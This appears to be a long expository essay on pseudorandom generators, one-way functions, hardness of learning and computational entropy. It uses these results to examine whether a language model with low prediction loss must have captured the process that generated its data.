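# What a predictor with limited computation cannot learn: pseudorandomness and hardness of learning

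## Why low loss seems to reveal the generating process, and where limited computation enters

A predictor is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a stream of data. Its accuracy is limited by randomness in the data and by how much computation it can do. Data may follow a short exact rule and still look like coin flips to every program that runs in a reasonable time. Cryptographers have studied such data since the early 1980s, because a cipher is of little use unless its output looks random to anyone without the key. Learning theorists then used their methods to show that no efficient procedure can learn certain simple rules from examples.

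These results bear on the argument that a language model that predicts text very well must contain some version of whatever produced the text. Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a predictor could deduce all of these from the text. The mathematics behind this claim is correct, but it is less clear what follows from it.

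### The loss identity

Write p for the distribution the data come from and q for the distribution a predictor assigns to them. The predictor's log loss is the average, over data x from p, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred:

L(q) = E[log 1/q(x)]

Logarithms are to base 2, so loss is measured in bits. For a language model, q(x) is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn, and the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the usual training objective as this sum divided by the length of the text.

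Log loss is also approximately the number of bits arithmetic coding needs to encode the sequence. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the first symbol. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, splits that part for the second symbol, and so on. The final interval has width q(x), and specifying a point inside it takes about log 1/q(x) bits. *Lossless Compression* (2025) puts the overhead at typically under 2 bits for an entire sequence. Training a model on log loss therefore trains it to compress, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains.

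No code can beat a certain average length. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the limit is the entropy of the source, H(p) = E[log 1/p(x)], which is the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the average for L(q) gives the identity on which the whole argument rests:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = E[log p(x)/q(x)]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same distribution. For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss. A predictor that treats the coin as fair has a loss of 1 bit per toss, and the difference of 0.189 bits is the divergence.

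So the only way to reach the minimum is to match the true distribution. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe the usual conclusion: the true process is a perfect model of itself, no model can do better on average, and so fitting a model by likelihood amounts to matching the process. (They dispute this for observers with limited computation.)

Nobody knows H(p) for something like English text, so we can't tell from a model's loss alone how far it is from the minimum. But when two models predict the same data, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences.

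### The same outputs from different machinery

The identity fixes the distribution over outputs but not the mechanism that produces them, even for a predictor with unlimited time. Suppose one machine tosses a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 and prints the result. Another tosses two fair coins and prints "heads" unless both land tails. Their outputs have the same distribution, so a predictor that stores only the number 0.75 reaches the minimum loss on either machine without representing its coins. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) make the general point in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that a model of a source built from samples "need not reveal how the source was originally implemented".

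A weaker version of the claim is still substantial. A perfect predictor of long sequences must give the right probabilities after every beginning that can occur. If a hidden fact about the process affects what comes next, and the earlier text contains evidence of that fact, the predictor's output must vary correctly with that evidence. The predictor must be equivalent to the process in this respect, whatever its internals look like.

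But this assumes that the predictor reaches the minimum loss. Consider Cao and Vempala's example of texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. A generator can easily produce them by picking two primes at random, multiplying them, and writing the product first. A predictor reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. With unlimited time, it could try every divisor, a procedure quite unlike the generator's, and its loss on the factors would be zero except for the uncertainty about their order. If factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, a predictor with limited time will fail when the primes are large enough.

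### Short programs, fast programs and functions that resist inversion

Entropy is a property of a distribution. The corresponding quantity for a single string x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Random strings almost never have a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. The chance that n fair coin flips have a complexity of n − c or less is below 2 to the power −c.

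The definition sets no limit on how long the program may run, and no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string. One can add a time limit t and count only programs that finish within t steps, but neither measure includes the work of finding a short description. Suppose a fast program produced a million-bit file from a 128-bit seed, which is the program's hidden starting input. The program and seed together form a short, fast description of the file, so the file's complexity is small with or without the time limit, however hard they are to find.

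An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most about n^c steps for some fixed c. Complexity theorists usually treat such algorithms as efficient. A probability is negligible if, for every c, it is below 1/k^c once the input length k is large enough. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^10 is not. This definition is useful because a negligible chance of success stays negligible when an attempt is repeated a polynomial number of times.

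A one-way function is a function f that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute and none can invert on typical inputs. Precisely, for every polynomial-time randomized algorithm A and a uniformly random input x,

Pr[A(f(x)) is an input that f maps to f(x)] is negligible.

A succeeds if it finds any suitable input, even if that input isn't the original x. Inversion must also be hard for almost all inputs, because a function that is hard to invert only in rare cases would be useless for hiding anything. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

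### Fresh seed and fixed seed

How much a hidden seed limits a predictor depends on whether the seed changes. Let G be a program that takes a seed s and a file number i and returns a file of 1,000 bits. The predictor is given G's source code and i, but not s. JAX, a software library for numerical computing, contains a real program of this type. Finzi and colleagues describe it as making random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the encryption key.

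Suppose G generates each file from a newly drawn 16-bit seed. There are 65,536 possible seeds, so the entropy is 16 bits per file if different seeds give different files. A predictor can achieve this loss by running G on every seed, discarding the seeds that disagree with the bits so far, and predicting the next bit from the rest. The first sixteen or so bits look like coin flips. After 26 bits, the expected number of wrong seeds remaining is about 0.001, so the rest of the file adds almost nothing to the loss. If one run of G takes a microsecond, the search takes less than a tenth of a second per file.

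If all files instead share the same seed, the predictor has to do the search only once, on roughly the first thirty bits of the first file. It can then store the seed and predict every later file perfectly.

A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If G is a good generator, no method is much faster than this search, and the two cases differ.

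If the seed is fresh for each file, no feasible predictor has low loss, even with help prepared in advance. The definition of a pseudorandom generator that Finzi and colleagues use gives the adversary a polynomial-length string of advice, which can hold any hints about G. These hints don't help, because the advice is fixed before the seed is chosen and so can't reveal it.

If the seed is fixed, G with the 128-bit seed written into it is a predictor with zero loss, and it runs as fast as G. But a training procedure given only the files will not find this predictor.

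| Seed length | Seed | Shannon entropy per 1,000-bit file | Feasible predictor with that loss | Loss after feasible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | fresh | 16 bits | exists | 16 bits |
| 16 bits | fixed | 0 | exists | 0 |
| 128 bits | fresh | 128 bits | does not exist | about 1,000 bits |
| 128 bits | fixed | 0 | exists | about 1,000 bits |

The entropy in the fixed rows is for one particular value of the seed. A seed written into the predictor is also information, so a strict count of the description length includes it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that recovering the data from its encoding also requires the model's parameters, so their bits belong in the total. But a fixed seed adds its 128 bits only once, however many files there are. For a million files, the description takes 128 bits plus the code of G. With fresh seeds it takes 128 million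 bits plus that code, and treating the files as coin flips takes a billion bits.

The fixed-seed case is at bottom a problem about learning a rule from examples, and the standard definition of success there is PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. There is a class of possible rules, each of which labels an input with 0 or 1. The learner receives random inputs x from a distribution D together with their labels f(x), where f is an unknown rule from the class. It PAC learns the class if, for every f in the class and every pair of tolerances ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h such that

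Pr[h(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε for a new x from D.

An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ. In general, h may take any form as long as it predicts. This makes a hardness result strong, because it rules out every good hypothesis an efficient learner could output, including those from which nobody could work out the true rule.

In the example, each seed defines one rule, which maps the address of a bit (file number and position) to its value. About 150 labelled bits are enough to identify the right rule among all 2^128, because a wrong seed matches each bit only half the time. A learner with unlimited time could therefore learn the rule from a few hundred bits, but a learner with limited time could not learn it even from a trillion more.

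### The computational gap

The computational gap is the lowest loss any efficient predictor can reach minus the Shannon entropy of the data. By the loss identity, it equals the smallest divergence KL(p‖q) over all efficient q. For the 128-bit generator with fresh seeds, it is about 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits per file. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version. If a pseudorandom generator stretches k bits to n, and no efficient test distinguishes its output from coin flips with an advantage above ε(k), then the output has Shannon entropy k, but the best polynomial-time model has a loss above n − 2 − nε(k). The best model here is the one that minimizes the total length of model and coded data.

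With a fixed seed, the computational gap is zero because an efficient predictor with the minimum loss exists. A trained model's loss is therefore the sum of the entropy, the computational gap, and any further loss that an efficient predictor could avoid but training did not eliminate. A loss curve shows only the total. If the loss stays at 1 bit per bit of data, the data may be real coin flips, the output of a generator with fresh seeds, or the output of a generator whose seed never changes.

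The identity still holds, but the inference from it changes, because a model can reach the lowest loss that any efficient predictor can reach without having captured the process. On generator output with fresh seeds, a predictor that always answers "one half" comes within a negligible amount of that loss, even though it contains nothing of G.

Most theorems in this area depend on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is itself an open problem. Researchers believe one-way functions exist because decades of attacks on the leading candidates have failed. Some results need other assumptions. For example, Goldberg and colleagues report that if the conjecture SZK ≠ BPP holds, there are sources that an efficient program can sample from but that no polynomial-time encoder can compress close to their entropy.

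The theorems also concern what happens as seeds grow without limit, whereas a real model has a fixed size and a fixed compute budget. A predictor that searches through every possible seed can easily find one of 16 bits. But a predictor that does only a modest amount of work per token may fail on problems that cryptographers consider easy. Finzi and colleagues suspect that milder separations, such as the one between quadratic time and higher powers, matter for machine learning too.

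## How a pseudorandom generator hides a short program

Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, gives the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator. Write U_k for a string of k fair coin flips. Let G be a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that turns every k-bit seed into n bits, where n depends on k and is always larger than k. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm D and every polynomial p,

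|Pr[D(G(U_k)) = 1] − Pr[D(U_n) = 1]| < 1/p(k) for all large enough k.

D is a test that reads an n-bit string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on G's output and the probability that it outputs 1 on n coin flips. Two distributions are indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage at telling them apart, so the definition requires G's output to be indistinguishable from coin flips.

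D may contain the code of G, since only the seed is secret, and it may run for much longer than G. A test with unlimited time could distinguish G's output from coin flips by running G on all 2^k seeds and outputting 1 if the string appears among the results. A string of n coin flips would pass that check with probability at most 2^(k−n).

Ordinary random number routines meet the weaker standard of passing a fixed list of statistical tests. A linear congruential generator, for example, repeatedly multiplies its state by a constant, adds another constant, takes the remainder after division by a prime p, and outputs the last bit. It passes many of the usual tests, but Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* describes it as completely predictable, because about log p bits of output are enough to recover the seed efficiently. Neural networks can also learn to predict some weak generators.

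The definition covers every efficient test, including those that train a model. One such test trains a model on the first 900,000 bits of a million-bit string, measures its loss on the last 100,000, and outputs 1 if the loss is below 0.99 bits per bit. On coin flips, the model would have to save 1,000 bits by luck, which has a probability of at most 2^(−1000). If the model reached that loss on one generator output in a thousand, the test would have an advantage of about 0.001. So no feasible training procedure can reach that loss even that often against a good generator, whatever the architecture or optimizer.

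### Yao's theorem

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced generators of this kind in 1982 and defined them in terms of prediction. A string is next-bit unpredictable if no efficient algorithm, given the first i − 1 bits, can guess bit i with probability more than negligibly above one half. In the same year, Andrew Yao gave the definition by tests and proved the two definitions equivalent, as *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) recounts.

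The easy direction turns a predictor into a test. Suppose a predictor guesses bit i of the generator's output correctly with probability 1/2 + e, given the first i − 1 bits. The test runs the predictor on the first i − 1 bits of its input and outputs 1 if the guess matches bit i. The test outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + e on the generator's output and exactly 1/2 on coin flips, so its advantage is e.

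The other direction is more surprising, because a test may examine the whole string at once and look for some pattern that has nothing to do with prediction. The proof uses a chain of hybrid strings, set out by Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of a cryptography course at MIT. Let H_i be a string whose first i bits come from G and whose remaining n − i bits are coin flips. H_0 is then all coin flips, and H_n is a complete output of G. Suppose a test A outputs 1 on H_n more often than on H_0, by a margin d. Write a_i for the probability that A outputs 1 on H_i. Then

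d = a_n − a_0 = (a_1 − a_0) + (a_2 − a_1) + … + (a_n − a_(n−1)).

The n differences add up to d, so at least one of them is d/n or more. Take such an i. The strings H_(i−1) and H_i differ only in bit i, which is a coin flip in the first and a real output bit in the second. A's behaviour therefore depends on whether bit i is right, and the following procedure uses this to predict it:

1. Take the first i − 1 bits of G's output.
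2. Toss a coin c for bit i, and toss coins for all later bits.
3. Run A on the resulting string. If A outputs 1, guess c. Otherwise guess the opposite of c.

Let r be the probability that A outputs 1 when c happens to be the right bit, and w the probability when c is wrong. Then a_i = r. Since a coin is right half the time, a_(i−1) = (r + w)/2. The guess is correct if c is right and A outputs 1, or if c is wrong and A outputs 0, which gives

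r/2 + (1 − w)/2 = 1/2 + (r − w)/2 = 1/2 + (a_i − a_(i−1)) ≥ 1/2 + d/n.

The predictor can use a good i that is built into it, or it can choose i at random and still achieve d/n on average.

Dividing by n doesn't affect the theorem, because n is polynomial in k and a non-negligible d stays non-negligible. But for a million-bit string, a test with an advantage of 0.1 guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.00001% of the time.

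The same argument works with whole files in place of bits. Suppose a test can distinguish m files, each made by G from a fresh seed, from m files of coin flips. Replacing the files one at a time yields a test on a single file with at least 1/m of the advantage, because the tester can make the other files itself. So a training set of many files from G is no more useful than the same number of files of coin flips.

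### What a negligible advantage is worth in log loss

A predictor that guesses a bit correctly with probability 1/2 + e, and assigns its guess that probability, has an average loss of

−(1/2 + e) log(1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) log(1/2 − e) ≈ 1 − 2.9e².

The constant is 2/ln 2, so a predictor that is right 51% of the time saves about 0.0003 bits per bit predicted, and one that is right 50.00001% of the time saves about 3 × 10^(−14).

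The saving can be larger if the predictor's accuracy varies from bit to bit and its probabilities reflect this. For example, a predictor that gives probability 1 to the correct value of one bit in a thousand, and 1/2 to each value of the rest, has an average advantage of only 0.0005 but saves 0.001 bits per bit. Even so, the average saving can't exceed 2.9e, where e is the advantage of guesses drawn at random from the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that occurred, it saved log₂(2q) bits, which is at most (2q − 1)/ln 2. The average of q is the success rate of the random guesses, 1/2 + e, so the average saving is at most 2e/ln 2. A negligible advantage therefore gives a negligible saving, however the predictor's probabilities vary from bit to bit.

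Now suppose G stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000,000 bits. Applying a function can't increase entropy, so the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits. An unlimited predictor can search through the seeds, as it could with 16-bit ones, and assign the actual string a probability of at least 2^(−128). Its total log loss is therefore at most 128 bits.

The asymptotic definition gives no number for an efficient predictor, but the Stanford notes also give a version for fixed lengths, in which no test that runs within t steps has an advantage above ε. Suppose t is more steps than anyone can run and ε is 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. Then no feasible predictor has an advantage above ε on any bit. Over the whole string it saves less than three millionths of a bit, so its total loss is practically 1,000,000 bits.

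Goldreich notes that the shortest program for a string can count as its "true explanation", whereas pseudorandomness concerns only the string's effect on an observer. G and its seed explain every bit of G's output, but the output has the same effect as coin flips on any feasible observer without the seed.

### Building a generator from a one-way function

A one-way function is hard to invert, but its output may still reveal a lot about its input. For example, if f is one-way, so is the function that maps (x, r) to (f(x), r), even though its output includes half of its input unchanged. Building a generator requires a hard-core bit of f, which is a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) with probability more than negligibly above one half.

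Blum and Micali found the first example, using f(x) = g^x mod p, where p is a large prime and g is a number whose powers mod p include every number from 1 to p − 1. Recovering x from f(x) is the discrete logarithm problem. The generator applies f repeatedly, starting from the seed, and outputs 1 for each value that is at most (p − 1)/2 and 0 for each larger value. With p = 19, g = 2 and seed 3, the values are 3, 8, 9, 18, 1, 2, 4, 16, 5, 13 and the output is 1110111010. A small table is enough to break this toy version, but for well-chosen primes of 600 digits, no known method on an ordinary computer can invert f.

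The easiest way to prove that the output is unpredictable is to consider its bits in reverse order. The output for a seed s is b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), .... Anyone who has f(s) can compute every bit after the first, so an efficient algorithm that predicted b(s) from the later bits could also guess b(s) from f(s), which the definition of a hard-core bit rules out. Because f is a permutation, the same reasoning applies at every position, and by Yao's theorem the reversed string is indistinguishable from coin flips. Reversing a string of coin flips doesn't change its distribution, so the original string is also indistinguishable from coin flips and therefore unpredictable in the forward direction.

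Yao extended the result to any one-way permutation, a one-way function f that maps the k-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. But his method applied f to many small pieces of the input to get a single hard-core bit, and Goldreich and Levin pointed out that this could destroy most of the security. In 1989 they found a much simpler hard-core bit, the parity of the bits of x at the positions where a random string r of the same length has a one. If f is one-way, no efficient algorithm can guess this parity from f(x) and r noticeably better than chance.

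To see why, suppose an algorithm guessed the parity correctly for every r. Running it on the r whose only 1 is at position i would reveal bit i of x, so repeating this for every i would invert f. If the algorithm were right for only 90% of strings, we could run it on a random r and again on r with its i-th bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when bit i of x is 1, and the algorithm gets both right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of r recovers the bit. A small advantage δ requires a more elaborate procedure, which produces a list of roughly 1/δ² candidates for x. Computing f on each one shows which is right.

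If f is a one-way permutation, this bit gives a generator directly. The generator maps (x, r) to f(x), r and the parity, which turns 2k bits into 2k + 1. The first 2k output bits are uniformly random because f is a permutation, and the last is unpredictable from them.

A generator whose output is only one bit longer than its seed can be run repeatedly to produce any polynomial number of pseudorandom bits. Each run outputs one bit and uses the others as the next seed. Kalai (2025) warns in *Lecture 4* that ordinary induction proves this secure only for a constant number of repetitions. A hybrid argument, which replaces the output bits with coin flips one at a time, proves it for any polynomial number.

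If f is not a permutation, f(x) may be far from uniform and may lose information about x. Håstad and colleagues deal with both problems by running many independent copies of f. They use hash functions to smooth out the uneven randomness in the outputs and to recover from the inputs the randomness that f lost. Along the way, they build a function whose output appears to have more entropy than it does, an early form of computational entropy.

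Their theorem is that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The proof that a generator yields a one-way function is short. Given a generator G that stretches k bits to 2k, define f(x, y) = G(x), where x and y are each k bits long. If an efficient algorithm could invert f, one could use it to distinguish G's output from random strings by trying to invert f on a string and checking the answer. This would often succeed on G's output, but a random 2k-bit string has an inverse with probability at most 2^(−k).

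The construction for arbitrary one-way functions needs a very long seed. According to Goldreich, the proof guarantees that a generator with a k-bit seed is about as secure as the one-way function on k^(1/8)-bit inputs. Ignoring other factors, matching the security of a function with 128-bit inputs would require a seed of 2^56 bits, or about nine petabytes. Later constructions need much shorter seeds. The loss of security is also far smaller for functions in which every output comes from roughly the same number of inputs, and Håstad and colleagues say this covers almost all the usual candidates.

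### From a generator to a pseudorandom function

A generator produces a string that one reads from the beginning, whereas a pseudorandom function gives direct access to any entry of a table far too long to write out. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build a function that no efficient test can tell from a table filled with coin flips, even if the test chooses which entries to look up.

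Suppose a generator's output is twice as long as its seed s. Its left half, G0(s), and its right half, G1(s), are each as long as s, so each can serve as a new seed. Repeating this produces a tree with s at the top and G0(s) and G1(s) below it on the left and right. The second level has four strings and the third has eight, from G0(G0(G0(s))) at the far left to G1(G1(G1(s))) at the far right. A three-bit input specifies a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For input 101, the path goes right to G1(s), left to G0(G1(s)), and right again to G1(G0(G1(s))), which is the value of the function.

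With 128 levels, the tree has 2^128 strings at the bottom, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of G. The proof again uses hybrids, this time replacing one level of the tree at a time with random strings. Some levels have too many positions to fill in, but a test that looks up q entries visits at most q positions on each level, so only those need random strings. The test's advantage is at most about 128q times the best advantage against G.

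A pseudorandom function uses a fixed seed to determine a label for every possible input. An efficient learner that doesn't know the seed can't predict the labels of new inputs, even if it chooses its own examples. Learning theorists use this to prove that some simple rules are hard to learn.

### The assumptions in practice

Håstad and colleagues list several candidates for one-way functions besides discrete logarithms, including factoring, decoding problems from coding theory, and the subset sum problem (finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total). Generators built from these problems are slow, so software usually uses ciphers such as AES or ChaCha20 instead. The JAX generator uses a cipher called Threefish, according to Finzi and colleagues. No one has proved that these ciphers are secure if factoring or a similar problem is hard. Engineers assume they are secure because years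 of attacks have failed.

If one candidate generator failed, others could still be secure. A large quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly, which would make Blum and Micali's generator predictable for any practical prime. But the best known general quantum attack on a good cipher only reduces a search through N seeds to about √N steps, and a longer seed makes up for that.

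If no one-way functions existed, every efficient generator would fail some efficient test for infinitely many seed lengths. By Yao's theorem, an efficient predictor could then guess the next bit of the generator's output noticeably better than chance. Encrypting long messages with a short key would no longer be secure, since the standard method combines the message with a generator's output. A proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because problems that are hard in the worst case can be easy on typical inputs.

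Even if one-way functions don't exist, predicting the output of an actual generator might still be impractical. An attack that takes k^10 steps for a k-bit seed runs in polynomial time, but it would need about 10^21 steps for a 128-bit seed.

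## Entropy as a computationally limited observer sees it

The output of a pseudorandom generator is an extreme case, since every bit of it looks random to an efficient observer. Most data look only partly random. If a file contains a page of English followed by an encrypted message, an efficient predictor could compress the page but not the message. Computational entropy is the amount of randomness a distribution appears to have to an efficient observer. Cryptographers have defined it in several ways, which agree only when computation is unlimited.

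Most of the definitions use min-entropy rather than Shannon entropy. A distribution has at least k bits of min-entropy if no outcome has probability above 2^(−k). For example, a source that prints a million zeros half the time and a million coin flips otherwise has Shannon entropy of about 500,001 bits. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because the all-zeros string has a probability of one half. Min-entropy suits cryptography because it limits how often an adversary can succeed by guessing the most likely value.

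### Three definitions

*Computational Analogues of Entropy* (Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson, 2003) compares three definitions of computational entropy. Each depends on a class of efficient tests, such as all circuits up to some size, and on a small error ε.

HILL entropy is named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. A distribution X has at least k bits of HILL entropy if there is a distribution Y, with at least k bits of min-entropy, that no efficient test can distinguish from X with an advantage above ε. Metric entropy reverses the order of the quantifiers. For each efficient test, there must be such a Y that the test can't distinguish from X, but Y may differ between tests.

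Yao entropy is about compression. X has at least k bits of it if, for every efficient compressor c and decompressor d that use compressed strings of some length l below k,

Pr[d(c(X)) = X] ≤ 2^(l−k) + ε.

The term 2^(l−k) is needed because some success is unavoidable. A decompressor can restore up to 2^l different strings, and a distribution with exactly k bits of min-entropy may give each of them a probability of 2^(−k), for a total of up to 2^(l−k).

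| Definition | X has at least k bits if | What would show that X has fewer |
|---|---|---|
| HILL | there is one Y with k bits of min-entropy that no efficient test distinguishes from X | for every such Y, some test that distinguishes it from X |
| Metric | for every efficient test, there is a Y with k bits of min-entropy that the test does not distinguish from X | one test that distinguishes X from every such Y |
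| Yao | no efficient compressor and decompressor restore X from l < k bits more often than the bound allows | one pair that does |

All three reduce to pseudorandomness when k equals the length n of the string. Only the uniform distribution has n bits of min-entropy, so Y must be uniform and the order of the quantifiers makes no difference. For smaller k, Barak and colleagues restate metric entropy in a form easier to compare with Yao entropy. X has k bits of metric entropy if, for every set D that an efficient test can recognise, X falls in D with probability at most |D|/2^k + ε. The condition for Yao entropy is nearly the same, but it applies only to sets whose members an efficient algorithm can compress and restore.

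### Exchanging the quantifiers

HILL entropy of k bits implies metric entropy of k bits, since the same Y works for every test. The converse fails for tests with very little memory. The counterexample is a random block repeated until it fills an n-bit string. The tests read the string once from left to right, with memory less than a tenth of the length of the block. For these tests, the metric entropy is close to n, because each test can check only a small part of the repetition and some high-entropy Y satisfies that part. But no high-entropy Y satisfies all of it, so the HILL entropy is tiny, even if the tests have only two bits of memory.

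For circuits of polynomial size, the two definitions are equivalent. If X has fewer than k bits of HILL entropy, then for every Y with k bits of min-entropy, some test of size s distinguishes Y from X with advantage ε. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a test, the other picks a Y, and the first player's payoff is the test's advantage. A random mixture of these Ys also has k bits of min-entropy, so the first player has a test with advantage ε against it too. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the first player can do equally well without seeing the other's choice, by drawing the test from a suitable distribution. The average of the tests under this distribution therefore distinguishes X from every such Y with advantage ε.

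That average may involve an enormous number of tests, so the proof replaces it with the average of 8n/δ² tests drawn at random. For any one string, the sample average is wrong by more than δ/2 with probability at most 2^(−2n). There are only 2^n strings, so some sample is accurate to within δ/2 on all of them. The average over that sample is a single test with an advantage of at least ε − δ, so X also has fewer than k bits of metric entropy.

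The test's size grows by a factor proportional to n/δ². For 1,000-bit strings and δ = 0.01, the sample contains 80 million tests. The definitions therefore agree when "efficient" means polynomial size, but they can give different values when the size limit is fixed. In a 2011 erratum, Barak and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the original proof. Their averaged test outputs a number between 0 and 1, but the definition requires an answer of 0 or 1. Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had shown in 2008 how to close this gap.

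### Data that are recognisable but incompressible

HILL entropy also implies Yao entropy. Suppose an efficient compressor and decompressor restored X from l bits with probability above 2^(l−k) + ε. One could then test a string by compressing it, decompressing the result and checking whether the original came back. A string drawn from any Y with k bits of min-entropy passes with probability at most 2^(l−k), so the test would distinguish X from every such Y.

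Barak and colleagues conjectured that the converse is false. Suppose an efficient test recognises a small set D, and X always falls in D. One can compress a member of D by hashing it to a short fingerprint that no other member shares. But the decompressor has to find the member of D with that fingerprint. This is easy with an oracle for NP, a hypothetical device that instantly solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Without one, the search may be infeasible even though checking each candidate is quick. So a proof that the two definitions differ has to assume or prove that some problems of this type are hard.

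In 2004, Wee gave the first evidence that HILL and Yao entropy can differ, in a setting where every algorithm can consult two oracles. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007) describe the oracles in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*. The first computes a random function whose outputs are longer than its inputs, and the second reports whether a given string is an output of that function. Let X be the function's output on a random input. An algorithm can use the second oracle to distinguish X from any distribution with much more entropy, so X has low HILL entropy. But knowing that a string is an output doesn't help an algorithm find the shorter input that produced it, so X has high Yao entropy.

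Hsiao and colleagues replaced the oracles with actual algorithms. They replaced the random function with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to λ bits, where λ can be any polynomial in n, such as n². They replaced the membership oracle with a zero-knowledge proof attached to each output, a string that convinces a verifier that the output came from G but reveals nothing else, not even the seed. Provers and verifiers need a public random string r, which the tests and compressors may also read. Each data point is an output of G paired with its proof.

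These pairs have fewer than 3n + 1 bits of HILL entropy. For nearly every r, each of the 2^n seeds has at most 2^(2n) valid proofs, so the verifier accepts at most 2^(3n) pairs. It accepts every genuine pair, but it accepts a sample from any distribution with 3n + 1 bits of min-entropy at most about half the time.

The Yao entropy of these pairs is at least λ. Zero knowledge means that an efficient simulator can produce a convincing proof and a matching r without the seed. If the simulator starts from λ coin flips instead of an output of G, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a genuine pair with its r. A compressor that shortened genuine pairs to fewer than λ bits would therefore do the same to simulated pairs, which is impossible because they contain λ coin flips.

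The result assumes that it is infeasible to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo a product of two large primes. It also depends on the public string r. Hsiao and colleagues present it as progress toward determining whether the definitions differ without such a string.

The separation limits prediction, because arithmetic coding turns an efficient next-bit predictor into an efficient compressor. Any such predictor therefore has a log loss of about λ bits or more on each pair. With λ = n², the loss is at least about n² bits, even though the data have at most about 3n bits of Shannon entropy. An efficient verifier still recognises genuine pairs every time, so high loss doesn't show that data lack structure an efficient program can detect.

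### Apparent entropy and log loss

Yao entropy gives only a lower bound on the loss of a next-bit predictor. Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, found an exact relation between loss and a version of HILL entropy that uses Shannon entropy instead of min-entropy. They consider predicting a variable B from a variable X, as a language model predicts the next token (B) from the text so far (X). B has at least k bits of pseudoentropy given X if some variable C has H(C|X) ≥ k and no efficient test distinguishes (X, B) from (X, C), where H(C|X) is the Shannon entropy that remains in C once X is known.

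The theorem applies when B can take only polynomially many values. B then has at least H(B|X) + δ bits of pseudoentropy given X if and only if every efficient algorithm that samples B from X has a divergence of more than δ from the true distribution. Both sides allow for errors that shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n. By the loss identity, a predictor's loss exceeds H(B|X) by this divergence, so the lowest loss an efficient predictor can reach on the next token is the token's pseudoentropy. The computational gap is the pseudoentropy minus the Shannon entropy.

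One direction follows from using the predictor as a test. Suppose no efficient test distinguishes B from some C with H(C|X) ≥ H(B|X) + δ, but a predictor has a divergence noticeably below δ. Its average loss is then noticeably below H(B|X) + δ on B and at least H(C|X) on C. A test that outputs 1 with probability proportional to the predictor's loss would therefore distinguish B from C, contradicting the assumption.

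The other direction turns a test into a predictor. Suppose B lacks the extra pseudoentropy, so some efficient test distinguishes it from each C with at least H(B|X) + δ bits. A min-max argument again gives a single test D that works against all of them. Define a predictor that gives each value b a probability proportional to 2^(kD(X,b)), and choose k so that its own entropy is exactly H(B|X) + δ. If C is a sample from this predictor, a short calculation gives

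KL = H(C|X) − H(B|X) − k × (advantage of D) = δ − k × (advantage of D).

The advantage is positive, so the divergence is at most δ. Language models use the same exponential step, called softmax, to turn scores into probabilities.

The limit on the number of values is essential. If f is a one-way permutation and X = f(B), no efficient algorithm can produce B from X, but B has almost no pseudoentropy given X, because a test can apply f to any candidate for B and compare the result with X. Predicting B one bit at a time avoids this problem because each bit has only two possible values.

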